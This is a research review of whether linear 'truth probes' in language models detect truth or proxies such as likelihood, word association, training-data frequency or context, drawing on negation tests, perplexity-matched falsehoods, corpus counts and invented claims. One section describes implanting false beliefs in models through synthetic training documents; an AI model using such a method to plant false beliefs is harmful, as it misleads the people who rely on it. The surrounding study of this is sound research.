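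The "likely" probe also may not have found the direction in which a model represents the likelihood of a finished claim. Its passages stop mid-sentence, whereas truth probes read the end of a complete statement. The 100th most likely token also often makes the passage ungrammatical, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models represent grammaticality partly separately from likelihood. The probe succeeded on one set and reversed on others, which is evidence that it learned something close to likelihood, but another likelihood probe might have transferred differently. Marks and Tegmark also did not count how often each claim occurs in the training corpus, and log probability is only a proxy for that frequency.

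*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reuses the "likely" dataset to compare probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's usual activations with probes trained on centroids, which are vectors meant to capture the mapping that one component of the layer applies to its input. The centroid probes transferred better from "likely" to true and false statements, which the paper interprets as confirmation that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But a likelihood probe should transfer well to any set in which the true wording is the more likely one, so better transfer on average could also mean that centroids represent likelihood more clearly. Results on the negated sets alone would help distinguish these explanations.

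### Why negation is a good test

A probe may also detect whether two words belong together. Marks and Tegmark call this feature "close association" and give the example of Beijing and China. It differs from the likelihood of a sentence, since a sentence can be improbable for many reasons unrelated to its word pairs. On affirmative statements about capitals, companies or chemical symbols, however, association coincides with truth almost perfectly. Negated statements can separate the two, since "Paris is not in France" is false but contains a familiar pair, while "Paris is not in Japan" is true and doesn't.

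A linear probe can't pass this test just by combining association with a detector for the word "not". Let a be +1 for a familiar word pair and −1 for an unfamiliar one, and let p, the statement's polarity, be +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. A statement is then true when a × p is +1. Suppose the probe's score is a weighted sum of a and p plus a constant c. Its scores for the two kinds of true statement, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two kinds of false statement, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). For the probe to classify all four kinds correctly, the first total would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. So if a linear probe gets all four kinds right, the model must already have combined the word pair with the negation.

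Early probes failed this test. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. They trained the probes on statements about several subjects, using three late layers of LLaMA 30b, and tested them on a subject they had not seen. The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

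This is worse than guessing but much better than the roughly 18 percent expected from a probe that ignored "not", so the probes had not learned pure association either. Levinstein and Herrmann next added the affirmative facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53 and 60 percent. When they swapped the two negated sets, training with the negated facts and testing on the negated company statements, accuracy was 57 to 63 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann took these results as evidence that the probes had learned only a correlate of truth.

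### Two directions in place of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that preserves a truth direction. They argued that a probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a blend of two directions, one of which reverses under negation. Their model of an activation x is

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector t_P is a "polarity-sensitive" direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

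Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares from affirmative and negated statements on six subjects, including cities, translations, chemical symbols and inventors. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They also repeatedly trained on all but one subject and tested on the one left out. In these tests, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. t_G also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which had been in the training data. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models.

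The polarity-sensitive direction may be less mysterious than its name suggests. For these simple statements τ = a × p, so τp = a × p × p = a. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + a t_P

and t_P is then just the direction of association. It also has the sign one would expect of likelihood, because in both polarities the model gives the familiar pair the higher probability. The data on negation can't tell these readings of t_P apart. They do show that something besides association or likelihood separates true from false, since t_G keeps its sign when both rivals reverse.

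The formula also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. The true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P, so a mean-difference probe has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). A true negated statement differs from the average of its own dataset by t_G − t_P. Relative to that average, its score is

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the score is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe performs at chance. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly, even though its direction still contains t_P at full strength.

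### How the balance changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative city sentences were almost perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On the negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Their AUROC on negated sentences recovered in the middle layers, and the probes then classified both kinds well.

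Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions:

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | What the formula predicts for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | near chance |
| Middle layers and later | falling | larger than t_P | correct |

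The formula is exact only for mean-difference probes, and Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, but the pattern matches their results. It also matches Marks and Tegmark's earlier plots of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis that separated true from false city sentences pointed the opposite way from the axis for the negated sentences. Deeper in the model the two axes were at right angles, and later still they aligned. The vectors t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P go through the same sequence as t_G grows from much shorter than t_P to much longer.

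Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They describe the early probes as mostly capturing sentence polarity. That can't be quite right, because every sentence in the affirmative training set has the same polarity, and a probe cannot learn from a feature that never varies. A probe that tracked association or likelihood would produce the observed reversal. In either case, accuracy on held-out affirmative statements does not reveal the problem, because it is already near perfect at layer 4.

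This complicates a second explanation of the failures on negation, that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, again on six subjects. The probes failed on all six subjects for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. One of the four probes was the neural network that Levinstein and Herrmann had tested. It also succeeded on the strongest model, so the paper attributes the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes.

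Success in that comparison meant only an AUROC above 0.5. The paper also used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore be due to layer depth. But depth is unlikely to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used late layers, where the probes of Poulis and colleagues transfer best.

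Model size also seems to affect how models represent the truth of number comparisons. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth of a sentence, much as adding "not" does. In Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one, so a probe that used the first direction would rank false "smaller than" statements above true ones. For LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along a common direction.

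*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also tests whether probes create truth directions out of arbitrary activations. When the researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the AUROC of the four probes on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The direction therefore comes from the model's training, but this control can't show whether it represents truth or likelihood, because a model with random weights has learned neither.

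### From sums to cities, and from cities to counting

Arithmetic gives a stricter test of transfer because a sum such as "37 + 15 = 52" shares almost no vocabulary with a sentence about Paris. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on single sums whose false answers were wrong by at most 10. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.96 over three sets of city sentences (affirmative, negated and joined by "and"). An average that high requires an AUROC of at least 0.86 on the negated set.

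The correct answers to the training sums are presumably also the likelier ones, so a probe could have learned likelihood from them. If it had relied on likelihood, it should have ranked the negated city sentences in reverse, but it ranked them correctly. This is good evidence that, at this depth, sums and city sentences share a feature other than likelihood or the familiarity of a word pair.

But the shared feature does not extend very far. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to the city sentences. Probes trained on city sentences did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the lists of five.

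The activations therefore contained information about which counting statements were true, but mostly along a different direction. If a truth direction has to work across all kinds of statement, these probes did not find one. Poulis and colleagues caution that their harder statements are also longer, so length may account for part of the drop. Their probes also read only the last token, and the information may be stored elsewhere.

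### Falsehoods chosen to be plausible

Many of the false statements in the standard sets are absurd. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the sentence "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a probe could classify as false just because people are unlikely to write it. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues replaced such sentences with falsehoods to which the model under test assigns about the same probability as the truth.

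They measured likelihood by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log probability per token, so a lower value means a more likely sentence. For each true statement, they filled the same template with every other value in the dataset, such as every other country. They kept the true statement only if its perplexity was among the lowest tenth of all the candidates, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the fact. They then drew one false candidate at random, favouring the most likely, from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true statement. The resulting false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

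On this data, a probe that detected only likelihood should be at most 50 percent accurate. Servedio and colleagues trained a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's on the original statements and tested it on the new ones. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, its accuracy over five subjects averaged 74 percent on the new statements and 83 percent on the original ones. Probes trained on the new statements reached 77 percent.

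| Subject | Statements in the new set | Original training and test | Original training, new test | New training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 336 | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Elements | 118 | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 116 | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 326 | 87% | 78% | 83% |

The city results are hard to reconcile with a probe that detects only likelihood. The animal results might fit such a probe, since 58 percent of 116 statements is not clearly better than chance. Scores may fall here because the probe relied partly on likelihood, or because the model has lower confidence that a plausible falsehood is false. The second model in the study, OPT-6.7b, averaged at most 65 percent at any layer on the new statements, which suggests that the probe's accuracy depends on the model as well as on the wording.

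Matching true and false statements on perplexity does little to remove differences in how closely their subjects and values are associated. Servedio and colleagues noticed that models consistently gave certain values a lower perplexity whatever the subject, so a false statement may match the true one because it ends in a common word. For example, "Vientiane is a city in India" could be as likely as "Vientiane is a city in Laos" because India is mentioned much more often than Laos. Vientiane would still be more closely associated with Laos, so a probe that detected association would classify both statements correctly. The negated sets are better evidence against the possibility that a probe detects association.

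Servedio and colleagues cite findings that models often assign similar perplexity to sentences that were in their training data and sentences that were not, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a model knows a fact.

### Answers the models wrote themselves

In their second experiment, Servedio and colleagues used trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection instead of templates. They asked each model every question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They then trained probes on answers to questions from 13 of 14 quiz websites and tested them on the remaining one.

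Accuracy was poor, averaging 56 to 59 percent for Llama-2-7b, depending on the layer, and 56 to 58 percent for OPT-6.7b. Choosing the best threshold on separate data did not improve it much. Two other question sets gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that such probes are inadequate for judging a model's own output in realistic use.

This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to catch errors, but it is weaker evidence of what the probes detect. The model gave right and wrong answers to these questions about equally often, so likelihood did little to distinguish them. The model also had no default belief to detect, because it did not answer consistently. A likelihood probe and a perfect probe for default belief should therefore both score close to 50 percent. Only a probe that recovered facts the model encoded but failed to express consistently could have done much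 better, and these probes found little sign of such facts.

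## How often a claim appears in training text

Counting how often a claim occurred in training requires the training data, which most developers keep private. Research on frequency therefore relies on a few models with public corpora, mainly the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile.

Claims are hard to count even with access to the training data. A text can convey that Baghdad is in Iraq in many ways, so researchers usually count the passages that mention both names. This co-occurrence count includes passages that deny the claim or say something else about the pair. The alternative, counting exact sequences of words, measures how familiar the wording is rather than how common the claim is. A truth probe could in principle detect either the familiarity of the wording or the frequency of the claim.

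### Frequent facts are the ones a model learns

How often a fact appears in training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, with prompts such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". The researchers counted the Dolma documents that mention both the subject and the correct answer. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count correlated with the probability of correct recall at r = 0.93. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but reached 0.95 by 125 billion.

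A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a correlation with the probability of recall must describe groups of facts with similar counts. Recall of individual facts is less predictable. Liu and colleagues chose the best document-count cut-off for each language and predicted that OLMo would recall every fact above it. These predictions were right for 60 to 84 percent of facts, depending on the language. In English, a cut-off of 108 documents gave 82 percent accuracy. But OLMo recalled roughly 80 percent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate.

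OLMo also recalled many facts that were rare in the language of the question. In Catalan, it recalled 384 facts with counts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, in which the same facts are common.

If models mostly learn frequent facts, a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects frequency will both be more accurate on frequent facts. Comparing a probe's accuracy with corpus counts therefore doesn't show which of the two it detects. To tell them apart, researchers need to test the probe on rare facts that the model has learned and common falsehoods that it has learned to reject.

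### Frequency and linear structure

Frequency also predicts how simply a model represents a relation. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns a middle-layer vector for "Miles Davis" into a final vector, from which it predicts "trumpet". This takes many nonlinear steps, but for some relations a single matrix W and vector b approximate the whole computation as o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's vector and o is the final vector. The same W and b work for nearly every musician.

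Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted such maps for 24 factual relations, using eight examples of each. To test a map, they used it to calculate a change to a subject's vector that should make the model predict a different object, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They call the share of successful edits the map's "causality". They also searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for about 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted how often each subject-object pair occurred in the same training sequence.

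The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together correlated with the relation's causality at r = 0.82. The correlation was lower for counts of subjects alone (0.66) and objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held whether the pairs reached the threshold early or late in training.

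Merullo and colleagues caution that they cannot draw causal conclusions about frequency, because training new models on altered corpora was too expensive. The relation between countries and their largest cities, for example, may be easier to represent than the relation between stars and their constellations for reasons unrelated to frequency.

The star relation is an exception. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when the prompt included five examples. The causality of the linear map was only 44 percent, so a model can know rare facts without representing the relation in this linear form. A map from subjects to objects is different from a truth direction, but if truth behaves similarly, a linear truth probe could miss rare facts that the model knows. Those misses would look like evidence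 that the probe detects frequency.

The training-frequency hypothesis also requires that a model's internals contain information about frequency, and Merullo and colleagues found evidence that they do. They trained a regression to estimate how often a term occurs in the corpus from how well the linear maps worked for it. For objects in relations the regression had not seen, about 70 percent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Regressions that used only the language model's output probabilities and accuracy did little better than guessing the average. The internals therefore contain information about frequency that these regressions did not recover from the output probabilities, which is a reason to treat frequency as a separate alternative to truth in explaining what probes detect.

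But estimates from these traces of how often a subject and object co-occur were only slightly better than guessing the average. A truth probe that tracked frequency would need something like this pair count, because "Baghdad" and "China" are both common words and only their combination is unusual. The regression also used the results of many edits to the model. A linear probe uses only one activation, and it is unclear whether it could recover a count from that.

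### Rewording familiar statements

True and false statements become harder to separate as their wording becomes less familiar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and three sets of questions with right and wrong answers. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the sentences, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was.

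Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version. A probe trained on clean sentences may fail on misspelt ones because of a fault in the probe. But if a probe trained on misspelt sentences also fails, the activations in the layer it reads probably separate true from false less well. Haller and colleagues chose that layer using the clean sentences, so other layers may still contain some of the information.

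On the original statements, linear and nonlinear probes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. It also fell on the other datasets and in most of the ten models. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, and there was hardly any in Gemma-3-4B. For one question set, Haller and colleagues also tested the probes on only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions but fell at about the same rate.

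Perplexity is only a proxy for frequency, so Haller and colleagues checked it by counting how often the six-word sequences in each statement occurred in the Dolma corpus. Across the different versions of Azaria and Mitchell's data, higher counts went with lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and OLMo-7B's AUROC fell as the counts fell. This comes close to comparing a truth probe with corpus counts, but it compares whole versions of a dataset, each of which contains both true and false statements. It therefore cannot show whether familiar statements get higher scores than unfamiliar ones.

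Both the familiarity account and the truth hypothesis can explain the decline. If a probe separates true from false statements because the true ones resemble training text more, typos that make both unfamiliar should narrow the gap. If it detects truth, typos could still narrow the gap, because a model that does not recognise a misspelt name cannot recall the facts associated with it. Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was correct. Its answers got worse even faster than the probes did, as expected if it had lost access to the facts.

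Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the probe on clean statements, applying it to statements with typos, and comparing its scores instead of its AUROC. If the probe measures familiarity, typos should move the scores of true statements towards "false". If typos only stop the model from recalling facts, the scores of true and false statements should both move towards the middle.

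Familiarity does not explain some of the results well. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced AUROC considerably. Familiar topics were also not consistently more robust. Performance fell sharply on American history questions, which had low perplexity, but held up better on electrical engineering questions, which had higher perplexity. The researchers concluded that coverage in the training data does not explain which topics are robust.

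Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC. Haller and colleagues infer that the activations represent negated statements well and that Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier failures were due to their probes. This doesn't follow, because a new probe trained only on negated statements can succeed by detecting association and reversing its sign.

### Claims that appear nowhere

Researchers can create claims with a corpus count of almost zero by inventing their subjects. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) made up cities, countries, drugs, diseases and dictionary words, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labelled these statements "neither", because no model can have learned whether they are true, and mixed them with true and false statements about real things.

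Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested several kinds of binary probe on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe and a probe based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions. Binary probes cannot answer "neither", so the researchers added conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. They counted the answer as "neither" if the set contained both labels or none. The probes still often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence.

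A confident "false" may not be a mistake, since any statement that places a non-existent city somewhere is arguably false. A confident "true" is harder to defend. It also conflicts with the idea that a probe measures only how common a claim is, because an invented claim is as rare as a claim can be. A high score from a binary probe is therefore only weak evidence that the model has any information about the statement.

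Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained probes on true, false and invented statements. These probes separated the invented statements from the others much better, and the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. The claim that the real city of Dharān is in Ecuador is about as unlikely to appear in the corpus as the claim that Staakess is in Marbate, so a probe that could use only claim frequency could not distinguish them. The model's activations must therefore contain more than claim frequency.

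However, the additional information may be how familiar the names are. A probe could recognise a "neither" statement by detecting strange-looking words like "Staakess" and "candigemia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements need more validation as stand-ins for information a model hasn't learned. They suggest using real facts that postdate a model's training data, which would avoid some of the strange words.

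### From memorised facts to a truth signal

A model can learn frequent facts without learning a truth direction. For example, it can complete "The capital of France is" correctly without representing whether finished sentences are true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis to explain why a model would represent this. Under this hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so representing that one claim is false helps a model predict the next.

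The paper supports this with a set of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2 percent of the mentions with a definite label were labelled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. For example, if an article accurately reports that a company did not pay its staff, the payment is labelled "certainly false" even though the article makes no false claim.

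The researchers then studied the hypothesis in small models trained on artificial data. Each text has four tokens, consisting of two subjects each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and both are random otherwise.

If a model has memorised the correct attributes and there are many possible ones, checking the first pair reduces its average loss on the second attribute by

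H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The benefit is 1 bit when half the texts are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

In the simplest, one-layer model, the check works by cancellation. The layer averages contributions from the subject and the attribute and adds the result to the current vector. "France" adds a vector for Paris and subtracts one for France. "Paris" adds a vector for France and subtracts one for Paris, so after "France, Paris" these vectors cancel. After "France, Rome", the vectors for Paris and Italy remain with a plus sign and those for France and Rome with a minus sign, so the total vector is longer after a false pair.

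The layer then rescales every vector to length 1. This shrinks the components of longer vectors more, including one that marks the position in the text and is the same in every text. If every contribution has strength 1, this component is 1/√2, or about 0.71, after a true pair and 1/√3, or about 0.58, after a false one. A linear probe can detect this difference. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

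The researchers also trained a more flexible one-layer model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in false texts. A linear probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. The separation appeared abruptly, around the time the model became less confident in false texts. It appeared later at ρ = 0.999, as expected, because distinguishing true from false texts helps less when fewer are false. It did not appear at ρ = 1, when no text is false.

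This sequence is evidence against the idea that truth directions come simply from how often claims appear in training text. The model had learned which pairs were common long before a linear probe could find any truth signal. The signal arose only when the data contained falsehoods that made it useful for prediction.

Once the signal exists, however, it cannot be used to distinguish truth from frequency. In this artificial world, the correct attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject, as the paper acknowledges. If the training texts had usually paired France with Rome, the same mechanism would mark "France, Rome" as true. The truth of a claim also cannot be separated from the reliability of its text, because the two claims in each text are either both correct or both random.

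Events happened in the same order in small models trained on pairs of English sentences with matching truth values. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that a general truth direction would develop.

The evidence from large models is less clear. Llama-3-8B's probability for a correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, but it would also happen if the model were continuing a pattern of wrong answers. The researchers also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They had each version complete a statement after a series of statements that were all true or all false, and trained a probe to tell the two contexts apart.

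| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Probe's AUROC for the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, recall and the probe's AUROC rose together, without the long delay seen in the small models. The researchers attribute this to new facts appearing throughout Pythia's training. But the results would look similar if learning more facts simply let a model recognise more false contexts. The researchers also found no sign that rescaling creates the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

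### Inferring truth from the kind of source

Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a related explanation in their 2024 paper *Personas as a way to model truthfulness in language models*. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, their explanation is that models learn to represent different kinds of author, some truthful and some not. This explanation assumes that true and false claims tend to use different vocabulary, so a model can infer an author's reliability from the style of a text. For example, an encyclopedic style might suggest a more reliable author than the casual style of a social media post.

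A truth signal developed even though the artificial texts contain no such clues. Style also cannot explain why probes separate "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" from "The city of Baghdad is in China", since both have the same style. A persona account could still explain this separation if false content is itself a clue to the author. The model would first detect that the claim conflicts with what it has learned, then infer that the author is unreliable.

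The two accounts then have much in common, and neither determines whether a truth probe detects conflict between a claim and the model's stored facts or the inferred reliability of the author. Texts that mix true and false claims could distinguish these. A true claim from an author who has just made several false ones should get a high score if the probe detects whether the claim conflicts with stored facts, and a low score if it detects the author's reliability.

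### Teaching a model false facts

Researchers can also make a false claim common in training text by adding synthetic documents that present it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies models trained this way.

Some of the experiments added warnings to this training data. In one, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the implanted belief for the most outlandish claims, which the researchers call egregious, but had no effect on more plausible falsehoods. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the documents with synthetic chats.

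For plausible falsehoods, then, repetition influenced the model's beliefs more than an explicit statement that the text was false. This supports a frequency account of how models acquire beliefs. It does not establish whether a truth probe detects frequency, because once a model believes an implanted fact, the training-frequency hypothesis and the default-belief reading both predict a high score. A high score would show only that the probe does not track facts about the world independently of what the model has learned.

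The egregious claims could help test whether a probe tracks frequency or belief. The documents repeat such a claim equally often with and without the notice, but a model trained with the notice believes it less. A probe that tracks frequency should therefore give the claim the same score in both models, while one that tracks default belief should give it a lower score in the model trained with the notice. However, fine-tuning concentrates the documents at the end of training, whereas an ordinary corpus spreads a claim throughout, and this difference may affect activations.

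### Frequent falsehoods against rare truths

None of these studies compares a truth probe's scores with corpus counts while holding truth fixed, so there is much less direct evidence on the training-frequency hypothesis than on the local completion hypothesis.

Haller and colleagues tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and AUROC was at least 0.75 on the original wording. But they also trained the probes on TruthfulQA. If the wrong answers in such a set are the more common claims, a probe can score well by detecting how common a claim is and labeling the common ones false. A proper test would train a probe on ordinary statements, in which common claims are mostly true, and then apply it to TruthfulQA without changing it.

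The test would need a model with a public corpus and four kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Possible example | If the probe reads truth | If it reads frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent truth | Paris is the capital of France | high | high |
| Rare truth | A little-known star with its correct constellation | high | low |
| Frequent falsehood | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | low | high |
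| Rare falsehood | The same star with a wrong constellation | low | low |

The rare truths and frequent falsehoods form the conflict set. Merullo and colleagues' star relation is a promising source of rare truths, since OLMo-7B got most of the answers right despite their low counts in the training text.

A probe may also read a mixture of the two. To measure this, researchers could fit the formula

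score = a + b × truth + c × log(1 + count)

to all four kinds of statement, with truth coded as 1 or 0. If the probe reads only truth, c should be about zero, and if it reads only frequency, b should be. The misconceptions will often be likelier sentences as well as more common claims, so the formula should also include the log probability of the statement. Otherwise, a large c could just mean that the probe reads likelihood.

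To estimate how often a misconception is asserted, researchers could read a sample of passages that mention its subject, such as the Great Wall and the Moon, and count how many make the claim in earnest. They would also have to remove any misconception that the model believes, since a high score for it would be consistent with default belief. Few frequent misconceptions may remain, because the ones a model has learned to reject are probably those its training data corrects most often, and corrections don't count as assertions of the claim.

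The frequent falsehoods would still be the more informative half of the conflict set. A rare truth might score low because the probe tracks frequency, because the model doesn't know the fact, or because the model represents it in a way that a linear probe misses. Of these explanations, only the first could also account for a high score on a common falsehood that the model consistently rejects, though the probe could be tracking something closely related to frequency instead.

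## Changing the text that comes before the statement

The text before a claim can change how likely the claim is as a continuation and what a reader would take the writer to believe, but not whether the claim is true or how often it appeared in the training data. Researchers can therefore hold a claim fixed, vary the text before it and see whether the probe's score changes. A probe that detects only truth, or only training frequency, should give the same score every time. A probe that detects likely wording or the writer's belief should give different scores, though the two kinds of probe would not always change their scores in the same contexts.

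A reversal, in which false answers consistently score above true ones, is stronger evidence than a change in score. Long or strange context may disrupt a probe that detects truth well in statements without context, but disruption alone should push its accuracy towards chance and would not explain a reversal.

### Premises and hypotheses

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tests how probes respond to evidence in the text. Each text contains one or more premises, followed by a hypothesis that the premises support or contradict.

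Some of the texts describe photographs, using sentences from the SNLI dataset. In one, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes a picture, and the hypothesis is that "The children are wet" does too. Other texts use school science questions from the EntailmentBank dataset. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, so they support "December" and contradict "June".

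Even without the premises, a model may have information about New York's winters, but it can't have learned whether the children are wet. It has no access to the picture, and the hypothesis is true or false only relative to the description.

Schouten and colleagues compared texts with affirmed premises, negated premises ("incorrect" in place of "correct"), unrelated premises, premises made of random letters, and no premises. They trained some probes on texts without premises and others on texts with affirmed premises. The table shows average probabilities for the mean-difference probe on Llama-2-7B. The "model output" rows use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "correct" and "incorrect", which are close to what a probe would detect if the local completion hypothesis were true.

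| Texts | Source of the score | Supported, premises affirmed | Supported, premises negated | Contradicted, premises affirmed | Contradicted, premises negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Model output | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Science | Probe trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Science | Probe trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Pictures | Model output | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
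| Pictures | Probe trained without premises | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Pictures | Probe trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The science results are evidence against the view that the probes detect only facts about the world or training-data frequency. Even the probe trained without premises gave supported answers an average of 0.71 after affirmed premises and 0.54 after negated ones, although New York's seasons and Llama's training data were the same in both versions.

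One might object that the affirmed premises only reminded the model of facts it needed. The consistency scores that Schouten and colleagues devised help to answer this. Let p(h) be the probability that the probe gives the hypothesis with no premise, and let PE, the premise effect, be the change when an affirmed premise comes first. The scores are

E1 = |p(h; random letters) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|

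E3 = max{(p(h; negated premise) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; negated premise) − p(h; affirmed premise)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 should be zero, because random letters and unrelated facts have no bearing on the hypothesis. E3 and E4 can't both be zero. E3 is zero if negating a premise never shifts the hypothesis in the same direction as affirming it, as expected if the model treats the text as true. E4 is zero if affirming and negating the premise have the same effect, as expected if the model relies on its own assessment of the premise.

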